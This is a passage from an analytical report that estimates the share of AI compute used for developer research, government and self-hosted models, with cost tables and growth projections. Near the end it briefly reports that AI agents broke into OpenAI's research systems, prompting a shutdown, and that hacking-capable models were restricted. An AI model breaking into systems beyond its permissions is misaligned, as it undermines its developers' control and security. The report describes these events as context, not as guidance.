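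Self-hosting can have a much larger share of compute than of tokens, because large models need memory even when they are idle. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. At 8 bits per parameter it takes up 671 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A company that hosts R1 this way needs at least nine H100s, even if it sends only one request a day. If all 67,500 company servers in the middle case ran models of that size, they would need about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 4 per cent of the running total, and process no more tokens than before.

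Private computers hardly affect the compute estimate. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model, compressed to about 1 bit per parameter, that generates about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. It had 633,000 downloads in 30 days. If each download had gone to a different laptop and all of them had run nonstop, they would have generated 2.4 trillion tokens a day. If one in ten had run for half an hour a day, the total would have been about 5 billion.

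The high case assumes about 120 million personal installations, each processing 100,000 tokens a day, the same as the law office. At the speeds assumed above, 42,000 H100s could handle that work, and 2,300 could handle the middle case. Hobbyists and small offices may make up most of the people who self-host, but tripling their number would change self-hosting's share of the world's compute by less than half a percentage point.

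The most useful missing number is therefore how many chips large organisations reserve for open-weight models. Some of these organisations are government bodies, and an analyst should include their servers only once in the broad count. Many companies send internal requests through gateways behind their own firewalls, which Asplund distinguishes from public services such as OpenRouter and Vercel. These gateways can log every token the company's servers process, and a sample of logs from a few hundred large firms would narrow the estimate more than any improvement in counting downloads.

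## Sizing government and classified workloads

Governments run open-weight models on their own servers, buy AI from commercial developers, and build computing centres. An analyst can divide government use into three layers. Civilian agencies mostly buy the same products as businesses, such as chatbot subscriptions for office staff. Armed forces and intelligence services use AI on networks that outsiders can't reach. State-owned computing centres run state work ranging from climate research to code-breaking.

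The broad count includes all three layers. Civilian agencies are the weakest case for inclusion, because a tax office that pays for a chatbot by the month can complain and cancel much as a business would. An analyst should list this layer separately so that readers can subtract it. Chips that a state owns but rents to companies aren't government use, and an analyst should classify them by what the companies do with them.

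### How a government differs from other customers

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found AI contracts at 28 of 441 US federal agencies, with the Pentagon accounting for 98.9 per cent of their potential value. That gives the Pentagon a lot of leverage, which it may use for reasons unrelated to reliability. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Denford and colleagues, this effectively ended Anthropic's work with the rest of the federal government too. A civilian agency that was happy with Claude therefore had to stop using it. *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other technology companies in May 2026.

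Secrecy limits what a developer can learn from its customers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that secret and top secret work runs in a special cloud that is "air-gapped", or physically cut off from other networks (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Only the government can use this cloud.

Armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable AI. For example, Michael described using it to choose when to strike a target that people have already selected, partly to avoid hitting friendly forces. A mistake there would matter far more to the military than a bad summary does to a law firm.

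### Contract ceilings and money committed

Reports of government AI contracts usually give a ceiling, the most the government could pay if it used every option. Denford and colleagues examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 and found a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the government had committed only $7.2 billion. Using the ceiling would overstate spending by a factor of nearly 13.

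The $200 million value of the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was also a ceiling. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size, and all four would reach the full sum only if the Pentagon exercised its options (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Even the $7.2 billion is a poor measure of AI use. The study covers contracts that mention AI in their description, so it can miss a general cloud contract through which an office uses Gemini. Public contract records also leave out classified deals. But the total also includes a lot of work that isn't running models. Nearly all the spending falls under two industry codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information. A consultancy planning an agency's AI strategy may use hardly any tokens.

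### What the federal inventories leave out

Most US agencies have to publish a list of their AI use cases each year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 from 56 agencies, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings gives 41 agencies and a rise of 69 per cent. Both sources have a 2025 total of about 3,600, so they must be using different totals for 2024. A 69 per cent rise implies a 2024 total of about 2,140.

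FedScoop reports that the lists exclude the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They also include projects that haven't started and some that have ended. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 listed use cases, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings says that agencies report their uses inconsistently and that the lists omit AI used by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

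A use case also has no fixed size. It might be a chatbot for 50,000 employees or a program that one scientist uses to count seals in photographs. Many don't involve language models. In an earlier study of 11 agencies, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 1,110 use cases in 2024, of which only 282 involved generative AI.

The inventories are still good enough to show that civilian use takes little compute. If each of the 1,818 deployed or piloted uses had ten H100s to itself, which is more than most need, the total would be about 18,000 chips. That is about 0.1 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025.

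### Counting users at the Pentagon

The Pentagon publishes more about its AI use than its secrecy might suggest. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Gemini on unclassified networks. By September 2026 it was extending ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

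Officials have counted the platform's users in different ways. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a press release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), reports over a million unique users after two months. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". In September, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a weekly figure. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports it as up to 2 million, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports it as more than 2 million. Before the platform opened, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used AI.

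Michael's claim of daily use is hard to believe. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced in June 2026 that over 1.6 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months (CDAO, 2026). If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user sent 12 to 56 prompts in half a year. At one prompt a day, 1.5 million people would send 90 million in two months. Most of the 1.5 million had probably only tried the service.

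The number of agents is even less clear. In April, a Pentagon official said staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks (DefenseScoop, 2026). CDAO claimed hundreds of thousands in June, but a July article, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), again reported more than 100,000. None of these sources gives the number of agents still in use.

GenAI.mil also provides little information about classified work. Stanley said in the summer that the Pentagon was considering moving the platform to higher classification levels. If that happens, a single user count could cover both routine office work and classified work, and an analyst would need to ask for separate figures.

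### State-owned computing

The United States government owns AI chips but hasn't published how many the Pentagon has. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes existing chip clusters as "fragmented, disconnected" and requests $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for what appears to be a closely related plan that includes secure data centres at several sites. The two sums may overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

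The Pentagon could buy about 660,000 H100-equivalents if it spent half of the $46 billion on hardware and the rest on buildings and power. That would be slightly more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. The calculation assumes a price of $35,000 per chip, including supporting hardware, based on xAI's Colossus, the largest system at the time of the estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus's 200,000 chips and their supporting hardware cost about $7 billion. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, so the number of H100-equivalents could be higher.

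But Congress hasn't approved the $46 billion, so an estimate for 2026 shouldn't include any of these chips. The money is part of a package outside the regular defence budget, a funding strategy that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity to its cloud regions for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. If all of that capacity powered GB200s, at 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it would support about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This is only a plan, and it includes unclassified regions that government contractors can also use. But if Amazon carries it out, estimates based on today's spending will quickly become too low.

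Pilz and colleagues provide the best-known comparison of public and private ownership. Across the 500 systems in their dataset, companies' share of computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, leaving at most a fifth for governments and universities. But the dataset covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. If it included every public system, public bodies would own at most 2 to 4 per cent of the world's total. If it missed public and private systems equally, their share could be as high as 20 per cent. The true figure is probably closer to the lower end, because governments tend to announce new supercomputers, except classified ones, while companies often don't disclose theirs. Epoch AI's newer ownership estimates set only a looser limit of 29 per cent, which is the share of the world's AI compute not owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft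 or Oracle.

Europe's public systems are small by comparison. Isambard-AI in Britain has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. Each GH200 counts as roughly one H100, so together the two systems would make up about 0.2 per cent of the chips running worldwide. Both mainly serve researchers.

In the Gulf and China, who owns computing capacity is a poor indicator of how much the government uses. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a campus built by the Abu Dhabi company G42, could power about 240,000 H100-equivalents, eight times as many as the two European systems combined. G42 has close ties to the state, but it planned the campus with OpenAI, which could use the chips to serve customers or train models. China's published total for computing capacity doesn't separate state from private owners. China's state-owned telecoms companies also rent computing to businesses,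 so even a complete list of owners wouldn't show how much capacity the government uses.

### An American estimate from spending

The government committed $7.2 billion over about two and a half years, or about $2.9 billion a year. An analyst has to subtract consulting and other services from this, then add contracts that the study missed. Both adjustments in the table are assumptions. The chip numbers use the same rental price of $2 an hour as the check on OpenAI's fleet.

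| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed per year | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Share that pays for models or chips | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Multiplier for missing contracts | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Spending on AI use per year** | **$0.14 billion** | **$0.58 billion** | **$4.3 billion** |
| H100-equivalents | 8,000 | 33,000 | 250,000 |
| Share of the world's running chips | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

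The middle estimate is just under 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026, and the high estimate is 13 per cent.

Federal spending was rising fast, so an average over two and a half years is too low for 2026. If three-quarters of the money was committed in the last 12 months, every result in the table would nearly double. But treating all the spending as chip rental makes the results too high, because the price of access to a model includes the developer's profit.

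### An American estimate from users

The other estimate starts with the 2 million people who use GenAI.mil in a week:

tokens per day = weekly users × prompts per user per week × tokens per prompt ÷ 7

The low case assumes one prompt a week, in line with CDAO's figures for the first six months. In the middle case, people use the service about twice each working day. The high case also assumes they regularly upload long documents, as in Michael's example of an employee who loads a stack of papers and asks for a draft report to Congress.

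| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Prompts per user per week | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Tokens per prompt | 2,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| **Tokens per day** | **0.6 billion** | **14 billion** | **286 billion** |
| Share of Google's API traffic | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Even the high estimate is tiny next to Google's API traffic in October 2026. The work would need very few chips, about 50 H100s for the middle estimate and about 1,000 for the high one, assuming the same 288 million tokens per H100 per day as for self-hosting. A model ten times as large would need ten times as many.

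Agents are the main reason this estimate could be too low. Suppose the Pentagon has 200,000 agents, and 1 per cent of them each process 100 million tokens a day, as much as a company server. Those 2,000 agents would add 200 billion tokens a day, 14 times the middle estimate for everybody else.

The middle estimate based on spending is about 660 times as many chips as the one based on users. The gap is so wide because GenAI.mil's user count covers people asking questions, mostly on unclassified networks, whereas government spending also pays for image analysis, specialised models and secure machines that may sit idle for much of the day. An analyst should therefore use the spending estimate for compute and treat the user estimate as a minimum for tokens.

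The developers' own totals already include some of the chips that serve the government, so adding either result to those totals would count some chips twice. Chips in an air-gapped cloud are more likely to be missing from the totals.

### How much could stay hidden

Classified capacity could be larger than these estimates, because contract records and inventories both leave out secret work. Ownership records can also mislead, because the Pentagon's budget request includes money for computing that contractors own and operate, and those chips would look like a company's. The same request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", the details of which are classified. Spent entirely on hardware at $35,000 per chip, that would buy about 69,000 H100-equivalents, twice the middle estimate for all federal use.

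A very large fleet would be much harder to hide. A million H100-equivalents would cost about $35 billion at the same price and draw more than 800 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is over 40 per cent of the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Chip makers' revenue would include the sale even if they never named the buyer, unless the government made the chips itself or bought them through secret channels. But sales data alone wouldn't reveal the fleet, because the chips running outside the five largest developers could easily include a million secret H100-equivalents.

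Power and construction are more revealing. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs substations, transmission lines or its own generators, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Local utilities and building firms would also know about it. Spreading the chips over ten sites would make each one less conspicuous, but the government would have to find power and land for all ten.

People can see a data centre without knowing what it is used for. The Army has picked companies to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, DefenseScoop reports, so a data centre on a military base may be serving ordinary businesses. A House defence bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases (Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). A Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors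 (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Either bill could make it easier to tell what such sites are used for, if the government publishes what it learns.

A hidden American fleet of tens of thousands of chips is quite plausible, but one of several million is very unlikely. For countries with less open budgets, analysts must rely more on satellite images, power supply and chip imports, so the range of their estimates should be wider.

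### Why a small share may still matter

The 69,000 chips that the classified budget line might buy are only 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute, but they could be used for work that most customers never do, such as choosing when to launch an air strike, tracking people across a city or searching for weaknesses in another country's power grid. The people most affected aren't the customer and may never learn that a model was involved, so they can't complain to the developer or take their money elsewhere.

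Governments have other ways to control such systems, including testing, military law and a chain of command. Whether these work better than customer pressure depends on the government, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Much of the AI use the Pentagon has made public is also mundane. Michael's examples include writing job descriptions, where a mistake is no more dangerous than it would be at a private company. An analyst should still list government work separately, even when it barely changes the total.

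## Adding the pieces into one estimate

Compute is the only unit with usable figures for developers, governments and self-hosting alike, so the combined estimate has to use it.

### Date, unit and denominator

The estimate is for the end of December 2025, the latest date for which Epoch AI gives the chip fleets of all five large American developers. OpenAI's accounts cover that calendar year, and Anthropic has published figures for half-years on either side of the date. The unit is the H100-equivalent of running capacity. Epoch AI estimates the capacity each developer had available but doesn't model how heavily the chips were used, so the results are shares of capacity.

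The 3.5 million chips can sensibly be compared with two totals. They make up 57 per cent of the five developers' own compute (about 6.1 million H100-equivalents), which is the share of the leading companies' computing that customers never see. They also make up 22 per cent of all running AI compute (about 16 million H100-equivalents, if chips take a quarter to install), which is the share of the world's AI computing that lies outside customer feedback.

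An older projection roughly agrees with the larger denominator. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about fast AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 18 million by December, which is between Epoch AI's figures for chips running and chips sold.

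The smaller denominator covers five developers and leaves out China. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that these five probably had the most compute, but that Epoch AI also chose them because it knows the American industry better.

### The narrow count

The narrow count is the five developers' compute multiplied by the share they use for research. Judging by its accounts, OpenAI used about 60 per cent of its compute for research in 2025, give or take 10 points. Epoch AI interprets the reported figures for OpenAI that year as a roughly even split between research and other uses. Anthropic's research share was at least 51 per cent in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 per cent a year later. A range of 50 to 65 per cent covers most of this evidence and gives a narrow count of 3.1 to 4.0 million H100-equivalents, or 19 to 25 per cent of all running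 AI compute.

This range applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's splits to Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which publish none. Those three have 52 per cent of the five developers' compute, so more than half of the narrow count is extrapolated.

There is some weak support for this in Google's case. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports a cost called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mainly shared AI research and came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that DeepMind was using on the order of a million H100-equivalents for research at the end of the year. That would be 63 per cent of DeepMind's estimated fleet, though the reported cost also includes legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI also thinks that xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, probably spent more on research compute than on inference in 2024. No similar evidence is available for Meta's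 lab.

### Government and self-hosted use

The broad count adds two much less certain quantities. For government use, the estimate from American contract spending was 8,000 H100-equivalents in the low case, 33,000 in the middle case and 250,000 in the high case. Government use also includes state-owned computing centres. For these, the low case includes only the two European systems described earlier, which together have about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The middle case assumes that such centres hold 1 per cent of the world's running compute, and the high case assumes 4 per cent, the top of the likely range for public ownership. The totals for government use are about 40,000, 200,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents. They leave out other governments' cloud contracts, but they include university machines that few people would call government use.

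Self-hosting needs so few chips in the low case that the number rounds to zero, and about 70,000 in the middle case. In the high case, self-hosting uses a tenth of the chips outside the five developers, or about a million.

A Deloitte forecast provides a rough check on that high value. It predicts that on-premises enterprise systems will be worth about $50 billion in 2026 and large data centres $400 billion or more, which puts the on-premises share at about 11 per cent. If that share also applied to compute, and half of the on-premises systems ran open-weight models, that half would account for about 0.9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses a dollar forecast for a later year and ignores self-hosting on rented machines, so it shows only that a million isn't absurd.

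Ownership data set a looser limit on government and self-hosted compute. Epoch AI finds that 29 per cent of AI compute belongs to owners outside the largest five, which comes to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The high values for government and self-hosting add up to 1.9 million. That is within the limit, but the 4.6 million also includes compute owned by Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and SpaceX.

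### Removing double counting

A ministry that runs Qwen on its own server is both a government user and a self-hoster. The middle case assumes that a tenth of government chips are used this way and subtracts 20,000 to avoid counting them twice. The low case includes no self-hosting, so there is no overlap to subtract. The high case assumes no overlap because it is meant as an upper limit. If every government chip in the high case ran an open-weight model, the broad count would fall from 5.9 to 5.0 million.

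When a tax office pays for ChatGPT, the chips it uses are already in OpenAI's total as serving compute, so an analyst should move them into the broad count without enlarging the denominator. When the denominator is the five developers' compute, the count should include only government work that runs on their fleets, and it should exclude self-hosting, which runs on other people's chips. The assumed share of the American government's use that runs on the five developers' fleets is zero in the low case, half in the middle case and all in the high case.

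Anthropic's total includes cloud-hosted inference, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10 per cent of the company's compute in 2025, but OpenAI's total probably leaves it out. Adding the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, at the high estimate of a quarter of OpenAI's own, would raise the five developers' total to 6.6 million. The narrow count's share of that total would fall from 57 to 53 per cent. Its share of all running compute wouldn't change, because the 16 million already includes Microsoft's chips.

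Developers that rent chips from one another create a fourth overlap. Epoch AI's figures for December 2025 avoid it by leaving chips that Google rents to Anthropic out of DeepMind's total. An analyst updating the estimate has to treat newer deals the same way, counting each chip once, under the developer that uses it. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, of which Anthropic was renting at least 280,000. Google agreed to rent roughly another 280,000 from October. Adding SpaceX's whole fleet to Anthropic's and Google's totals would count about 560,000 H100-equivalents twice, nearly as many as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

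### The combined estimate

The table gives compute in millions of H100-equivalents. "Inferred" means calculated from published evidence, and "assumed" means chosen by judgement. No row is fully measured. OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity and Anthropic's compute bill come closest, but both need further steps to convert them into a number of chips or a research share.

| | Low | Middle | High | Status |
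|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers' compute | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | Inferred |
| All running AI compute | 16 | 16 | 16 | Inferred |
| Research share | 50% | 57% | 65% | Inferred for two developers, assumed for three |
| **Narrow count** | **3.1** | **3.5** | **4.0** | Inferred and assumed |
| Government use | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Assumed, with some inferred inputs |
| Self-hosted models | 0 | 0.07 | 1.0 | Assumed |
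| Overlap of the two | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | Assumed |
| **Broad count** | **3.1** | **3.7** | **5.9** | Mostly inferred (low, middle), a third assumed additions (high) |
| Narrow count, share of five developers' compute | 50% | 57% | 65% | Inferred and assumed |
| Broad count, share of five developers' compute | 50% | 57% | 69% | Inferred and assumed |
| Narrow count, share of all running compute | 19% | 22% | 25% | Inferred and assumed |
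| Broad count, share of all running compute | 19% | 23% | 37% | Inferred and assumed |

In the middle case, government use and self-hosting add only about 1.5 percentage points to the share of all compute. They matter much more in the high case, which requires several uncertain inputs to be high at once.

The narrow count's share of all running compute is also closer to a minimum than a central estimate, because it includes research by only five companies and other organisations train models too.

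### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle narrow count and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Share of five developers' compute | Share of all running compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% |
| Research share of 50% or 65% at all five | 50–65% | 19–25% |
| Research share of 30% or 80% at DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI only | 43–69% | 16–26% |
| Five developers' total of 5 or 7.5 million | 57% | 18–27% |
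| World total of 12 million, if chips take two quarters to install | 57% | 29% |
| Training takes 10% or 45% of the chips outside the five | 57% | 28–50% |

The 29 per cent figure would fall to about 27 per cent if the longer installation time also lowered the estimates for Google's and Meta's labs. The most important unknown for the five developers' compute is how the three without published splits use their chips, and for the world's compute it is how much training happens outside those five.

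The 45 per cent in the last row comes from comparing the estimate with another figure from Deloitte, which puts inference at half of all AI compute in 2025. The other half would be about 8 million H100-equivalents. Even if none of the 3.5 million in the narrow count were used for inference, another 4.5 million outside the five developers would also have to be used for something else. That seems high, since many of those chips are used to select advertisements or answer users' requests, but there is no good measurement to check it against. Epoch AI has published the closest thing to a whole-market estimate, but it doesn't divide these chips between training and other uses. The two Chinese developers with public accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, are too small to help much. Their research spending would have rented only about 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour, and much larger companies such as ByteDance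 publish no comparable figure.

The choice of definition can change the estimate as much as the data can. A reader who thinks that only paying customers exert real pressure would add free users to the broad count. Free users took about 19 per cent of OpenAI's compute in 2025, if inference made up 40 per cent of its total compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access accounted for at most 7 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI resemble OpenAI, free users across the five developers account for about a million H100-equivalents. Adding them would raise the broad count from 57 to 74 per cent of the five developers' compute, and from 23 to 30 per cent of all running compute. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI may well give away a larger part of their service than OpenAI does. If they gave away all of it, the shares would be 86 and 34 per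 cent.

Someone who doubts that clicks are evidence of whether AI is controllable might also add recommender systems to the broad count. Epoch AI's middle estimates leave about 0.8 million running H100-equivalents for Meta's core business and 0.7 million for Google's internal work outside DeepMind. Google's figure also includes maps, translation and self-driving cars, so 1.5 million is an upper limit for the two companies' recommenders. Adding all 1.5 million would raise the broad count to about 33 per cent of running compute. The share of the five developers' compute wouldn't change, because Epoch AI excludes recommender systems from their totals.

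Reclassifying both groups would bring the broad count to about 39 per cent of the world's running compute, before adding any training outside the five developers.

### Checking someone else's figure

Four questions will catch most misleading comparisons.

1. Whose compute does the figure cover? Anthropic's research share of at least 66 per cent is for one developer, and quoting it as the world's share would triple the middle estimate of 22 per cent. A market figure can be narrow too. Futurum Research (2026) puts training at $16.3 billion, or 41.4 per cent of spending on infrastructure for AI platforms, which implies a market of about $39 billion. Renting all 16 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour would cost $280 billion a year.

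2. Which date does it describe? The Tribune reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its cloud bill for the whole of 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion. Dividing one year's fleet by another year's world total can therefore produce a badly wrong share even if both numbers are right.

3. Which unit does it use? Dollars, tokens and chips give different answers for the same developer, and chips sold differ from chips running. The middle narrow count is 22 per cent of the chips running at the end of 2025 but only 17 per cent of those sold.

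4. What does it leave out, and where does it put the doubtful cases? Free users, recommender systems and cloud-hosted models can each change the answer by several points. A split between training and inference needs particular care, because the inference half may include rollouts, synthetic data and staff use that no customer sees.

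## Projecting the share as AI does more AI research

The combined estimate describes December 2025. Since then, AI agents have become more useful to both developers' own researchers and paying customers, which gives developers a reason to devote more chips to each. The share outside customer feedback will rise or fall depending on which use grows faster.

### A model with three numbers

An analyst can project a developer's research share from its starting value and two growth rates. Let *s* be the share now, *r* the factor by which research compute grows each year, and *g* the factor by which serving compute grows. After *t* years:

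research share = s × rᵗ ÷ (s × rᵗ + (1 − s) × gᵗ)

Anthropic's research share was at least 66 per cent in the first half of 2026. If its research compute quadruples and its serving compute triples each year for two years, 66 units of research become 1,056 and 34 units of serving become 306, so research's share rises to 78 per cent. If serving quadruples and research triples instead, research's share falls to 52 per cent.

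| Research share now | After two years, if serving grows 4× and research 3× | After two years, if research grows 4× and serving 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 64% |
| 57% (five developers, middle case) | 43% | 70% |
| 60% (OpenAI, 2025) | 46% | 73% |
| 66% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | 52% | 78% |

Only the ratio between the two growth factors matters. If research grew by 40 per cent and serving by 5 per cent, the shares would be the same as if research quadrupled and serving tripled. If both grew by the same factor, the shares would not change.

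Developers reveal their total compute more often than their research compute, so it can be easier to calculate the new research share from growth in the total. If total compute grows by a factor *G* in a year, the new share is 1 − (1 − *s*) × *g* ÷ *G*. For example, if Anthropic's total compute quadrupled in a year and its serving compute tripled, its research share would rise from 66 to 74.5 per cent.

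The growth rates must be for compute, not usage, because customers' usage can grow much faster than the compute that serves it. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent, through lower prices and better efficiency. If efficiency accounted for the whole reduction, customers could run two-thirds more tasks on the same chips.

### What the record shows

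OpenAI's research share fell from roughly three-quarters in 2024 to about 60 per cent in 2025, or to about half if the press reports are right. Its research bill roughly doubled over that time, while its serving bill roughly quadrupled. Anthropic's research share rose from at least 51 per cent to at least 66 per cent in the year to mid-2026, as its research bill grew 4.9-fold and its serving bill 2.7-fold.

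Both changes were more lopsided than the fourfold and threefold growth in the example. Two more years at the same rates would take Anthropic's share to 87 per cent and OpenAI's to 27 per cent. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the companies sell similar products and compete for the same researchers, and such a wide gap would be surprising. One year's change also depends on when new chips arrive and when demand surges. Anthropic's share may already have changed direction, since its third-quarter accounts are consistent with a share anywhere from under half to about 68 per cent.

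### Why research might take more of the compute

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one was at most 1 per cent in January. It could have ended the period anywhere from a few per cent to most of research compute. Internal agents' token use grew only about 22-fold over the same period, perhaps because that figure also covers teams outside research, such as sales and finance.

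This growth took place within research compute. If the agents ran on chips that would otherwise have run experiments, OpenAI's research share didn't change. The share rises only if agents make research valuable enough for a developer to give it chips that could have served customers.

Anthropic's $18,000 safety project, mentioned earlier, suggests how that could happen. It tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Anthropic reports that its agents closed 97 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. If agents could do as well on commercially important problems, $18,000 of compute would often be a low price for the result.

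A developer might also reserve its best models for internal use for longer, as Stix and colleagues expect. This would raise the research share only if the developer also gave research the chips that would have served the new model to customers, because customers could keep using the previous model on as many chips as before.

Anthropic's plans point towards more research, though less clearly than Mowshowitz suggests when he describes its business plan as built on "closing the loop". In its June essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic presents closing the loop as a possible future stage, dated "20XX?", and says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI has a more definite goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

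Both companies expect compute to matter more as people do less of the work. Anthropic writes that if AI systems could build their own successors, progress would depend on the supply of compute and on how efficiently the systems used it. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A developer in that position would directly slow its own research with every chip it used to serve customers.

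Some developers might eventually make more money by using a model than by selling access to it. For instance, a company with an unusually good model for chemistry could keep the model to itself and sell the drugs it helped to discover. Patients and regulators would judge the drugs, but no customer would see the model's work. This argument is speculative, and the developer would also have to be good at a second business, such as running clinical trials.

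Weak sales could raise the research share too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade and would owe about 80 per cent of that even if it didn't use the capacity. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the chips, and its researchers could use them at little extra cost.

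### Why customers might take more of the compute

Serving customers has become very profitable per chip. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $6.84 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving. About $4.50 of that was left after subtracting the serving cost, fees to cloud partners and marketing. A dollar spent on research compute would have to be expected to generate at least that much future profit to be a better use of the money.

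This comparison uses an average, and the next customer might pay less than the average. Anthropic also gave research at least two-thirds of its compute during a shortage, when it could have sold more. Its managers presumably thought the research was worth more than the lost sales, unless they couldn't move chips quickly enough.

So far, prices have stayed high enough for revenue to grow faster than compute costs. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368 per cent on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300 per cent. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year before. Anthropic also says it preserved its margins when it cut the cost of using its newer models.

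The improvements that make agents better researchers also make them better products. A model that can work alone for a day on a training problem can probably do the same on a bank's software. OpenAI says more capable models let businesses fix processes that once took too much specialist time, so customers find more work worth paying for. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but market prices support its other claim, that demand for models was growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and attributes the tight supply mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

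A safety pause at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provides little evidence that such pauses also free chips for customers. On 20 July, after finding that agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with new restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work, but OpenAI hasn't said what happened to the idle chips.

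The effect of a later restriction is clearer. On 7 August, OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure research systems because they might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A limit on one model may therefore barely change the research share. A pause in all training would have a larger effect, but only if the developer could switch the chips to serving customers before the pause ended.

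### The money that research needs from customers

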